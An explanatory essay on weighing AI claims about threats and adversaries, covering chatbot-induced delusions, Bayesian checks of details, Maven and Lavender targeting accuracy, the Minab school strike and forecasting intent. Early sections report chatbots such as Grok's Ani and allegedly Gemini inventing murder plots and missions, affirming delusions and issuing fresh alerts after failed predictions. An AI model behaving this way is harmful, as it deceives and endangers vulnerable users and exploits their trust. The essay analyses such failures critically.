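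The warning itself should hardly have changed his mind. Nothing in the BBC's account suggests that Grok could read xAI's internal records or had any other way to learn of a murder plot. Ani would have been about as likely to describe a plot whether or not one existed, so the warning's likelihood ratio was about 1. Such warnings also come up when there is no plot. The BBC spoke to 14 people who had delusions after using AI, and many had come to believe that somebody was watching them. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a test of five chatbots in which Grok built on whatever delusion the simulated user brought up.

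A chatbot's agreement can also be uninformative. A Japanese neurologist whom the BBC calls Taka became convinced on a train that his backpack contained a bomb, and he says ChatGPT confirmed it. Police checked the bag and found nothing. The chat logs he shared don't cover that exchange, so his account of its reply rests on memory. If ChatGPT would have said yes whether or not there was a bomb, its answer gave him no information about the bag.

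### Why the real names proved so little

Hourican checked the parts of the surprising claim that he could, as careful people do, but he chose the wrong parts to check.

If xAI really had held a meeting about him, and Ani had read the log, the names would almost certainly have been real, with a probability of perhaps 95% to allow for the odd error. If Ani had made the meeting up, the probability would still have been perhaps 90%, because a language model learns the names of a famous company's executives from its training text, and the names of many junior staff are on the web. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06, so finding that the names were real would raise a chance of one in a million to about 1.06 in a million.

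The figures are guesses, but it is hard to find plausible ones that would help Hourican's case much. An AI can also give accurate information about obscure people without inside access. Cluley (2025), in *Privacy concerns raised as Grok AI found to be a stalker's best friend*, reports that Grok gave out ordinary people's home addresses when reporters typed in little more than a name and the word "address".

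Checking more names doesn't help, because names from one chatbot are not separate pieces of evidence. Ten names, each with a ratio of 1.06, would multiply the odds by about 1.8 only if they were separate. If the chatbot has enough information about a company to get three of its employees right, it will probably get the rest right. The name of the surveillance firm adds little for the same reason.

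Hourican's check of the names could hardly count in favor of the plot, but finding a false name would have counted a little against it. On the same guesses, a false name turns up 5% of the time if the story is true and 10% of the time if the chatbot invented it, so finding one would have halved the odds that the story was true.

### The drone and the empty street

The drone deserves more weight, because Hourican saw and filmed it himself. A large drone over one house for two weeks is unusual. Suppose someone under surveillance would have a 30% chance of noticing a drone like this, and anyone else would have a 1% chance of seeing one in a given fortnight, since surveyors, police and hobbyists all fly them. The likelihood ratio is then 30, compared with 18 for the alarm in the ship example.

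But the drone is mainly evidence that somebody was watching the area. It is much weaker evidence that xAI was paying, and almost no evidence that killers would arrive at three in the morning. Even if Hourican applied the full factor of 30 to the murder plot, a prior of one in a million would rise to only 30 in a million.

Ani's explanation of the drone added no evidence to what Hourican could see for himself. PC Gamer reports that Ani worked real events, including the drone, into its story after Hourican had told it about them. Predicting a drone over the house before anybody there had seen one would have been a striking success, but Ani could have explained any drone, or a parked car, once he had mentioned it. The same seems to apply to the phone. Ani's timetable for the killing included a phone that suddenly locks, but according to the BBC, Hourican's passcode had already failed when Ani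 gave it.

A man who believes somebody is watching him also notices and remembers more of what happens around him, and many different events would seem to confirm his belief. Suppose there are twenty kinds of suspicious event, such as a drone, a phone fault, a silent call or a stranger at the gate, and each has a 5% chance of happening by coincidence in any two weeks. The chance that at least one happens is about 64%. As evidence for the warning, the fact that something strange happened therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.6, even though each event is unlikely. The BBC's article gives no explanation for the drone or the phone, and both may well have ordinary ones.

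The empty street was better evidence than anything before it, because Ani had given a specific time and place. If the plot was real and went as described, there was perhaps a 90% chance that somebody would be there at three o'clock. If there was no plot, there was about a 99% chance that the street would be quiet. The likelihood ratio for an empty street is therefore 10/99, so finding nobody there should have cut the odds of the plot to about a tenth of what they had been.

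When Hourican confronted it, Ani said that the killers wouldn't come because "they won't risk it". Real killers might sometimes lose their nerve, but anyone who thinks they would have called it off half the time must also think they would have come only half the time, and so must give less weight to their arrival if they do come. An excuse made only after the killers fail to appear lets the listener skip this adjustment. The listener can prevent this by writing down beforehand what would count against the claim.

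Something similar allegedly happened to Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida whose father is suing Google over his suicide. According to Court Watch, Google's chatbot Gemini reportedly gave him the coordinates of a cargo hub at Miami's airport and details of a truck that would be carrying a robot. He went there armed. The cargo hub was real, but the truck never came, and when he reported this, Gemini allegedly responded with a new alert. These are claims in a lawsuit, and no court has ruled on them in the accounts cited here, but they fit a familiar pattern in which the AI is right about details anyone could look up but wrong about a secret event.

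Hourican told the BBC that if a van had happened to be outside, he would have smashed its front window with the hammer. But vans often park on residential streets, so one could have been there by coincidence. If there was a 20% chance of one being there anyway, its presence would have multiplied the odds that the plot was real by only 4.5, and the plot would still have been extremely unlikely.

### Why a detailed story persuades

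Each detail added to a story is one more thing that can be wrong. Suppose, very generously, there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody was coming to harm Hourican. Suppose also that such people would come at three in the morning one time in five, and would use a van half of those times. The chance that somebody was coming at three in a van is then 1 in 10,000. Adding a call sign and an altitude makes the whole story even less likely. Yet "they are coming at three in a van" is much more frightening than "somebody may want to hurt you", and it feels more like something the speaker must know.

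The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In their best-known experiment, people read about Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. About 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The first can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The description made the feminist part easy to picture, and people seem to have judged how well the story fitted Linda rather than how likely it was.

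In another experiment, in 1982, they asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The forecasters gave the longer scenario a higher probability, though it can only happen if the shorter one does. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. An AI system writing about an enemy's intentions will usually include reasons of this kind, because the text it learned from contains connected explanations.

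One could reasonably object that detail often makes a human witness more credible, but this doesn't carry over well to chatbots. Somebody who was at the scene can describe the color of the door, while a liar may avoid such details for fear that somebody will check. A detailed report can then deserve more trust than a vague one, because the detail is evidence about the witness, even though the longer story was less likely to be true before anyone told it. Trusting detail is a sensible habit among people, and it is probably part of why the fallacy is so tempting. But a language model can produce a call sign as easily as a vague warning, whether it has data or not, and it has no fear of exposure. The detail therefore makes the complete story less likely and provides almost no evidence about the source to make up for it.

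A wrong detail doesn't refute the rest of a report. If a report places a launcher in the third valley under a green net, and the net turns out to be brown, the launcher may still be there. The listener has to separate the claim that matters for the decision from the incidental details.

### Which details are worth checking

Before checking a detail, the listener should ask how likely it is to prove correct if the claim is true, and how likely if the AI made the claim up. The detail is worth checking only if these two probabilities are far apart. If they are nearly equal, confirming the detail provides little evidence for the claim, but may still make the listener more confident in it.

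The table shows how the rule would have sorted the details in Hourican's case. The percentages are rough guesses, and the last two columns show how the check changes the odds that the plot was real.

| Detail | Correct if the plot is real | Correct if the chatbot made it up | If it proves correct | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people named work at xAI | 95% | 90% | × 1.06 | × 0.5 |
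| A drone is over the house, as he had already told Ani | 100% | 100% | × 1 | Cannot happen |
| The drone is at a new position that he had not told Ani | 80% | 10% | × 8 | × 0.22 |
| Somebody comes at 3 a.m. | 90% | 1% | × 90 | × 0.10 |

The names were nearly useless as evidence because they were the easiest thing to check. Whatever a person can find with a quick search was probably in the model's training text or within reach of its search tool. The useful details are those that the AI could get right only if it had access to the secret facts, and that the listener can check without going through the AI. They also have to be specific enough that an observation could show them to be false, such as "300 yards west of your house at nine o'clock" rather than "someone is watching you."

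Details that the listener supplied don't help confirm the AI's claim, even if the listener has forgotten supplying them. Someone who saves the conversation can search it for "drone" to see who brought it up first. An analyst can check in the same way whether weapons parts first came up in their own question.

Whether a check is worth making also depends on how demanding and dangerous it is. The 3 a.m. prediction was the most informative detail in the table, but Hourican tested it by walking into the street with a hammer. He could have learned the same thing from behind a locked door or by calling the police, and Ani itself had told him to play them the recording. A likelihood ratio of 5 may justify a check that is safe and takes little time or money, but a riskier or more demanding check should offer stronger evidence.

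By this rule, the officers who received the report about the Chinese ship had little reason to confirm the ship's name, flag or position, because those would have been right whatever it was carrying. They had good reason to ask for the manifest entry or intercepted message behind the claim about nuclear components, because a sound report should have been based on one that a specialist could read and recognize.

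## How would an AI know where an adversary is, and how often is it right?

An AI system can learn where a missile launcher is only if a camera, a radio receiver or a person detected the launcher and the data reached the system. If the system has no such data, checking the details of its claim about the launcher's location is mostly a waste of effort.

AI systems differ enormously in the information they can access. A chatbot without tools has only the text it learned from, which usually ends months before the conversation. A chatbot with a search tool can also read what people have published, which might include a villager's video of the launcher but usually won't. Maven Smart System, the software that the US military uses to find targets and assign weapons to them, has access to far more. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through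 it in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, and the number has grown since.

Even with 179 sources, an AI may lack a particular fact, because perhaps none of them covered the third valley this week. The listener has to ask which source supports the claim and when it collected the data. When the software retrieved an image doesn't show how old the image is, since an analyst can open a photograph this morning that a satellite took in 2019.

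### From a sensor to a sentence

A claim about where an adversary is passes through several steps before anyone reads it, and each step has its own typical error. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's image work in 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists detecting, identifying and attributing objects among the agency's tasks.

An AI's information about where an adversary is starts with a sensor or an observer, and weather limits both. The Star's *No winter lull in the age of drone warfare* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone officer who likes light snow because footprints lead to hidden Russian soldiers. In heavier snow the drones lose visibility, and Russian forces use that time to slip through. The typical error at this stage is to conclude that an area is empty because nothing was detected there.

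Next, a program has to detect that something is there. Computer-vision models do this by matching patterns they learned from labelled pictures, perhaps 10,000 for a single model. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven, describes some early mistakes. In Somalia in 2017 the software labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan a year later it mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. But software can also detect things faster than people. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found the man in less than a second.

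A box on a video screen shows where an object is in the image, but software still has to calculate where it is on the map. In 2017 Maven's developers paired it with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program that does this, according to a report reposted by Deep Blue Horizon (2017). The calculation depends on where the drone was and which way its camera pointed. If the recorded direction is off by half a degree, an object five kilometers away will be placed about 44 meters from its true position, possibly in the house next door.

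A person or a program then has to identify the object. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If he is telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it.

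People make this kind of mistake without AI too. In 2018 a US task force in Somalia watched live video of everyone who got into a pickup truck and mistook a woman and her four-year-old daughter for an adult man, according to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023). At sea, the difficulty is often identifying the ship. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss algorithms that can detect something on the water but may not recognize the specific ship, or may lose track of it.

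Fusion software combines the sighting with other records, such as phone signals and radar tracks. It can treat old entries as current, count one truck twice, or merge two trucks into one.

A language model may then turn the result into prose. CSIS describes a March 2026 demonstration in which Palantir, which builds Maven Smart System, loaded drone detections into an AI agent that generated recommendations from them. Manson points out that the language models in Maven don't find the targets, though they speed up the work around them. Qualifications tend to get lost at this step. "Possible launcher, 60% confidence, image from 04:10, position good to 50 meters" can easily become "There is a launcher in the third valley."

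If each of the six steps from the sensor reading to the AI's statement is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the statement is right only about 74% of the time.

### Why a chatbot without data still gives coordinates

A language model can state a location without any of the earlier steps. It has learned from text that answers to "Where is the launcher?" contain place names and numbers. It can give a latitude to four decimal places, a precision of about 11 meters on the ground, as easily as to one, so the extra digits don't show that anybody measured the location.

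In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues say that models guess partly because some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell because spelling is regular and every word appears many times, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. A launcher's position last night is even harder to get right, because it doesn't appear in the training text at all.

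The other reason is how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. If an adversary is in one of five valleys, a model that picks a valley at random scores 0.2 points on average, while a model that admits it doesn't know scores zero. Developers who choose the model with the best score will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

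Kalai and his co-authors propose that each question state how confident the model should be before answering, and that mistakes lose more points when this threshold is higher. If the threshold is 75%, a mistake loses three points. The random guess among five valleys then scores 0.2 minus 2.4, or −2.2 on average, so "I don't know" becomes the better answer.

A model doesn't have to make up an answer. Developers can train it to decline, and it has less need to guess if it has a live search tool. The argument explains why models tend to make up answers, but not how often any current model invents enemy positions. Because of this tendency, a listener can't infer from an answer, however exact, that the AI had access to information about the adversary.

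An invented claim can also include real coordinates, as allegedly happened with the Miami cargo hub in the Gavalas lawsuit. Training text often gives the positions of airports, ports and military bases, so a model can place an imaginary truck at a real airport.

### What the accuracy figures measure

When a system does have data, there are at least two ways to measure how often it is right. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. The imaginary alarm system for ships had a recall of 90% but a precision of only about 15%. Someone told "there is a tank behind that wood" needs to know the precision, while someone told "the road is clear" needs to know the recall, because the danger is then the tanks the system missed.

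The most widely quoted figures for Maven come from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting. According to The Kyiv Independent's summary, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with Maven's figure falling to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes the human group as analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and reports that Maven's training data came heavily from deserts. These figures seem to measure recall, the share of actual tanks that were correctly identified. Neither summary gives the number of pictures in the test or how often Maven labelled something else a tank, so readers can't work out how likely a Maven detection is to be correct.

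Other figures suggest that precision was the bigger problem. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), citing Manson's book, reports that more than half of the early software's detections were wrong even after special operators in Somalia had begun to find it useful. Yet Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. The figures come from different places, but they could both be true even of one system. Suppose some footage shows 100 people and vehicles, and the software labels 80 of them correctly but also draws boxes around 90 rocks and bushes. It has found 80% of the real objects, but 53% of its detections are wrong.

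*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometer in Ukraine long after the US military had deployed it there. At that rate, an area ten kilometers on a side would have 1,000 false detections. If the area held 50 Russian vehicles and Maven found 60% of them, only 30 of 1,030 detections would be right, or about 3%. Such detections can still help an analyst who would otherwise search the whole area by eye, but they would be a terrible basis for a strike without further checks.

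Performance also depends on the place. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against yellow dust. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. The corps also tests its algorithms every 90 days. A general there, Cogbill, gave the system a grade of "C" in 2024, according to AFCEA. He described staff standing over the analysts while the software labels something a tank and the analyst responds. If the test judges the software by whether the analyst agrees, it counts a mistake that both of them make as a success.

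The 60% figure is more than two years old. CSIS writes that Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no newer error rate. The 60% figure is therefore not a fair measure of Maven's accuracy today, though it would be rash to assume that Maven has caught up with the analysts in every kind of terrain.

**Lavender** is an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. An investigation by the magazine +972, excerpted by Longreads (2024), reported that the army knew the system made "errors" in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with little or no connection to a militant group. Lavender marked 37,000 people, according to Common Dreams. If 10% of those were errors, it wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

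An error rate of 10% means a precision of 90%, but this isn't comparable with Maven's much lower figures. It is fairly clear whether a picture shows a tank, but whether a person counts as a militant depends on where the army draws the line. According to The Conversation, the army reportedly loosened its criteria to include lower-ranking people on weaker evidence. Under a looser definition, more of the people the system marks as militants count as correct, so the error rate can fall without the system improving. The Israeli military responded that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the relevant legal definitions.

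The 10% figure also seems to leave out cases where the person wasn't where the army thought. Lavender used phones to identify people, and phones change hands. An intelligence officer known as B. said that if a suspect had given his phone to his son, his older brother or a stranger, the army would bomb that person at home. He said most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind. A companion system called Where's Daddy? tracked suspects to their houses. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it was better at finding the house than at establishing whether the man was in it. One source said the army had attacked many houses while the target was out. Suppose 90% of the people on a list are the right people, and 80% of those are at home when the bomb falls. Then only 72% of the strikes hit the person they were meant for, even if every strike hits the right house.

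Working out where somebody took a photograph is a different skill, which depends on clues such as road markings, plants and shop signs. PIGEON, a model Haas, Skreta and colleagues presented in 2024, placed more than 40% of its guesses within 25 kilometers of the correct location in a worldwide test on street-level pictures. In 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat tested 20 general-purpose models on 25 travel photographs, and some of OpenAI's models did better than Google's image-search tool. Newer models have very likely improved on both results.

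But a circle with a radius of 25 kilometers covers almost 2,000 square kilometers, which is precise enough to identify the province but not to target an attack. Even a perfect match establishes only where the camera was. Somebody may have taken the picture months ago or faked part of it. In 2026, ISW found videos in which Russian sources had used AI to insert soldiers into real places.

None of these figures shows whether the software made attacks more accurate. Shabibi examined that question for Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017, in a study that the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026. Civilian harm rose afterward, and Shabibi found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. But the number of US strikes that Maven aided is classified, so outsiders can't compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. Among other changes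 in those years, the White House had loosened the rules for attacking, according to The Intercept's account of the 2018 pickup strike.

The death counts are also disputed. US Africa Command acknowledges six civilian deaths from its operations in Somalia, while Airwars estimates as many as 170, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*. Shabibi's study is therefore decent evidence against the claim that Maven made these strikes visibly safer, but weak evidence that Maven caused the additional deaths.

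### How a location goes out of date

The farthest a vehicle can have gone is its top speed multiplied by the time since it was last seen. If a drone saw a truck 30 minutes ago and the truck can travel at up to 40 km/h, it could now be anywhere within 20 kilometers of that spot, an area of about 1,257 square kilometers (π × 20²). Doubling the delay quadruples the area.

| Time since the sighting | Person on foot, up to 5 km/h | Vehicle, up to 40 km/h |
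|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.02 km² | 1.4 km² |
| 15 minutes | 4.9 km² | 314 km² |
| 30 minutes | 20 km² | 1,257 km² |
| 743 minutes | 12,000 km² | 771,000 km² |

In an early exercise by the 18th Airborne Corps, soldiers used satellite pictures and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, then took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, to pass the target digitally to a Marine missile system. A real tank might have moved in that time. Soldiers can now pass on a target in under a minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. In Ukraine, a central review in Kyiv used to delay satellite pictures by hours or days, but UNITED24 Media reports that some now reach a soldier's device within 15 minutes.

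These areas are upper limits, because trucks mostly keep to roads and a crew that is hiding may not move for days. But a crew that has noticed the drone has a good reason to leave at once. A commander can estimate how far the launcher may have moved only if the claim includes the time of the sighting. Kraus notes that when the 18th Airborne Corps passed possible targets to Ukraine in 2022, it often included a time stamp with the position. If a chatbot says only that a launcher "is" in the third valley, it leaves out the time of the sighting, which is the most useful number.

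Buildings don't drive away, so their coordinates stay right. What goes out of date is the record of what the building is.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The target list gave the correct location but described the school as a military facility, a description that had been wrong for almost a decade.

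The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. The Pentagon had not released its report when the article appeared in September, so most of what follows depends on what those officials chose to tell the newspaper.

The school stood on land that had been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. It was less than 100 yards from a Guard naval base, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), which cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images. A wall separating the school from the base first appears in the images between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own entrances by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings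 on the ground.

In 2019 an American analyst noted the changes in a system that was not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody corrected the database, as Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports.

That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

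The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that the targeting staff used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. That would date the imagery to about 2019, but commercial pictures had shown the walls by 2017 and the soccer pitch by 2018. Either the images were older than reported, or the school was visible and nobody recognized it. Newer pictures would have solved the first problem but not necessarily the second.

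In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven included it in the recommended targets for the first day. Drawing up such a list and checking each target against the operation's aims used to take hours, but much of that work now took minutes. Human reviewers still had to check the proposal, but The New Indian Express explains that they were confident the site was military and so had little reason to object.

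The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams map where civilians live and work around a target, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams looked at the Minab site, and it is unclear whether they would have spotted the school if they had.

The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials in March, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. The figures for children don't necessarily conflict, because Livingstone's leaves out older children, but the death tolls may come from different counts. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have.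 By September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

People disagree about how much AI contributed to the school strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (March 2026) blames the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Former officials told him that the compound would have been on a list the military had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. He adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Software that compared new pictures with old ones could have detected the walls, and a simple internet search could have found the school, which was in Iranian business listings.

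The officials who described the Pentagon's investigation six months later described a larger role for AI. They said some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

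The two accounts are mostly compatible. The false entry was there because people had failed to correct it, and it would have been false even if nobody had used AI. But someone could still have caught it in the last days before the strike, and staff have less reason to check records themselves if they believe software is doing it. The published evidence doesn't establish whether anyone skipped a check on this site for that reason. There is therefore good evidence that the databases failed, while AI's contribution is plausible but hard to measure.

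The speed of the campaign made old records more dangerous, whoever was to blame for them. Suppose a target list has 1,000 sites, 1% of them change their use each year, and nobody checks them for seven years. About 7% of the entries, or nearly 70, would then be wrong. A staff that attacks ten sites a day has some chance of finding these errors before it reaches those sites, but a staff that attacks the whole list in a day has to find them all before it starts.

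After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag contradictions. A person familiar with the work told reporters that these functions had already caught some. This supports Albergotti's view that AI could help prevent such mistakes. But software can only flag contradictions between records it can read, and in 2026 the analyst's 2019 note was still in a system with no link to the targeting database.

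## Can an AI know what an adversary intends?

An overhead photograph can show a launcher, but not what the crew's commander intends to do with it. An AI system has to infer that intention from other evidence, such as an order, a phone call, a fuel delivery or the adversary's past conduct.

Sometimes an adversary has no definite intention to infer. A government may move missiles forward before deciding whether to fire them. Or it may intend to fire only if enemy ships enter a strait, in which case neither "it will fire" nor "it won't fire" is an accurate description of its intention. Even when the adversary has made a firm decision, most of its own side may not know about it. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Russian soldiers near the border believed they were on an exercise. Their phone calls, even perfectly transcribed, would have given an AI sincere but mistaken evidence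 that Russia was not about to invade.

Acting on a claim about an adversary's intention can also change that intention. Suppose an AI warns of an attack on Friday, the defender sends reinforcements on Thursday, and the attacker calls it off. The warning then looks like a false alarm, although it may have been correct when the AI gave it.

### Secrets and mysteries

In 1994, Joseph Nye, who chaired the US National Intelligence Council, distinguished secrets from mysteries. A secret is something that somebody knows and that a spy could steal or a sensor could detect, such as how many missiles of a certain type a country has. A mystery is a question that nobody can answer yet, so even a good spy can't steal the answer. Nye's example was whether the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, would be able to control inflation a year later, which Yeltsin himself didn't know.

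The question "Does it plan to attack?" usually mixes a secret, such as whether the general staff has written a plan, with a mystery, such as whether an undecided leader will approve it next month. More intercepts can help an AI with the secret, but no source can offer more than a probability on the mystery. A chatbot that says "they have decided to attack in March" may be claiming to know more than the adversary's own leader does.

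Even the secret part of an adversary's intentions is hard to learn. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) lists foreign leaders' intentions among the things that perhaps only human spies will be able to obtain, however much AI improves technical collection. Mulligan is a former CIA case officer defending his old profession, but a leader can keep a decision off every computer and phone. He also warns that a paid informant can now use a language model to invent plausible reports. Even an accurate AI summary of such a report would repeat the fabrication.

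Intelligence writers also distinguish capability, what an adversary could do, from intention, what it means to do. Capability usually changes slowly because tanks and trained crews take years to produce, while a leader can change intentions quickly. This is why military planners often prepare for what an enemy could do. But capability alone is poor evidence of intention. For example, Britain has nuclear missiles that could destroy American cities, but American officials don't expect it to fire them at the United States.

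The opposite mistake is to dismiss an intention because the adversary seems unable to carry it out. According to a 2023 New York Times investigation, Israeli officials obtained Hamas's plan for the 7 October attack more than a year before it happened and judged it beyond the group's abilities.

### Routes from evidence to intention

An intercepted plan is the most direct evidence of intent. The main error is to mistake a plan for a decision, since military staffs write plans for many wars they never expect to fight. Plans meant to be carried out also change. In January 1940 a German aircraft came down in Belgium carrying genuine documents about an invasion of the Low Countries. Germany attacked in May, after moving its main thrust to the Ardennes. An accurate summary of the captured papers would have been right about the intention to invade but wrong about the month and the main route.

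An adversary's preparations are easier to see than its intentions, but an exercise or a bluff can look the same as the start of a war. In July 1990 many officials in Washington and the Arab capitals thought Iraq's troops near Kuwait were there to apply pressure over oil and debt, until Iraq invaded on 2 August. Suppose an army that masses at a border attacks one time in ten. If it moves blood supplies forward before 80% of attacks but only 10% of bluffs, seeing the supplies move multiplies the odds of attack by 8 and raises the chance from 10% to about 47%. A bluffer wants the other side to see the tanks, so expensive preparations that the adversary tries to hide are usually better evidence.

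**Past behavior** supplies a base rate, and AI systems are good at collecting these. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says their main advantage is the ability to ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit historical rates. The method fails when the adversary does something for the first time. In September 1962, when the first Soviet missiles had already reached Cuba, a US intelligence estimate judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would base nuclear missiles there, partly because that would break with Soviet practice.

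**Incentives** are what the adversary stands to gain or lose. The main error here is mirror-imaging, the analysts' term for assuming that the adversary reasons as we do. After the invasion of Ukraine, the head of the French armed forces, Thierry Burkhard, said French intelligence had expected the losses from conquering the country to deter Russia. It had judged those losses correctly but overestimated how much they would matter to Putin.

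**Simulation** means having an AI play the adversary and seeing what it does. The simulated leader may behave like the model rather than like the real leader. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models in a simulated US-China crisis could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Repeating the simulation doesn't fix this. If the simulated leader attacks in 80 of 100 runs, that measures how consistently the model produces an attack from that briefing. The chance that the real leader attacks could be very different.

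### Operation RYAN

The Soviet Union tried several of these routes at once in the early 1980s, with the help of a computer. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its senior officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence set up a joint program to detect any such preparations early, called RYAN from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

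Moscow sent lists of things to watch to its officers abroad. Officers in London had to note lit windows and parked cars at government buildings and track the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid. The lists also covered church leaders and bankers, because Soviet ideas about who runs a capitalist country led Moscow to expect that they would get advance notice.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, later said that he and his colleagues doubted the threat but reported alarming signs because Moscow asked for them. If officers would have sent such reports whether or not an attack was coming, the reports were almost worthless as evidence, even when officers in a dozen capitals agreed, because they were all responding to the same request.

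A secret American review from 1990, declassified in 2015, describes the KGB's computer model. The model combined about 40,000 weighted military, economic and political items into one score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 or more and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

Even with 40,000 correct entries, this number would have measured only relative strength, not intent. Treating it as a warning of attack required assuming that the United States would attack once it was strong enough. The United States had not attacked in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons, which was good evidence against that assumption.

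Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were, especially during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. US intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see an imminent danger of war. The 1990 review took the fear seriously and concluded that the United States might have unknowingly put relations on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the story that the exercise nearly led to war is largely a myth.

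Documents that the US State Department published in 2021 describe Soviet air units in East Germany preparing aircraft with nuclear bombs during the exercise. This is good evidence that some commanders took precautions, but weaker evidence that the leadership expected an attack. Historians still disagreed nearly forty years later, even with many of the papers open, about what the Soviet leaders had believed and intended during that week in 1983.

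### Forecasting the Iran war as it happened

Old crises are a poor test of AI models because the outcome may be in their training text. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, avoided this by using the war with Iran, which began after the five models they tested had finished training. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026. For each moment, they gave the models only news articles published before it, up to about 120,000 tokens (word fragments), and asked three to five questions whose answers they could later check, for a total of 42 questions.

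Each model gave a probability for each event. An outcome counts as 1 if the event had happened by the cutoff and 0 if it hadn't. A model's score is 1 minus the average distance between its probabilities and the outcomes. A model that gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.8 on that event, and one that gives 50% to every event scores 0.5 overall.

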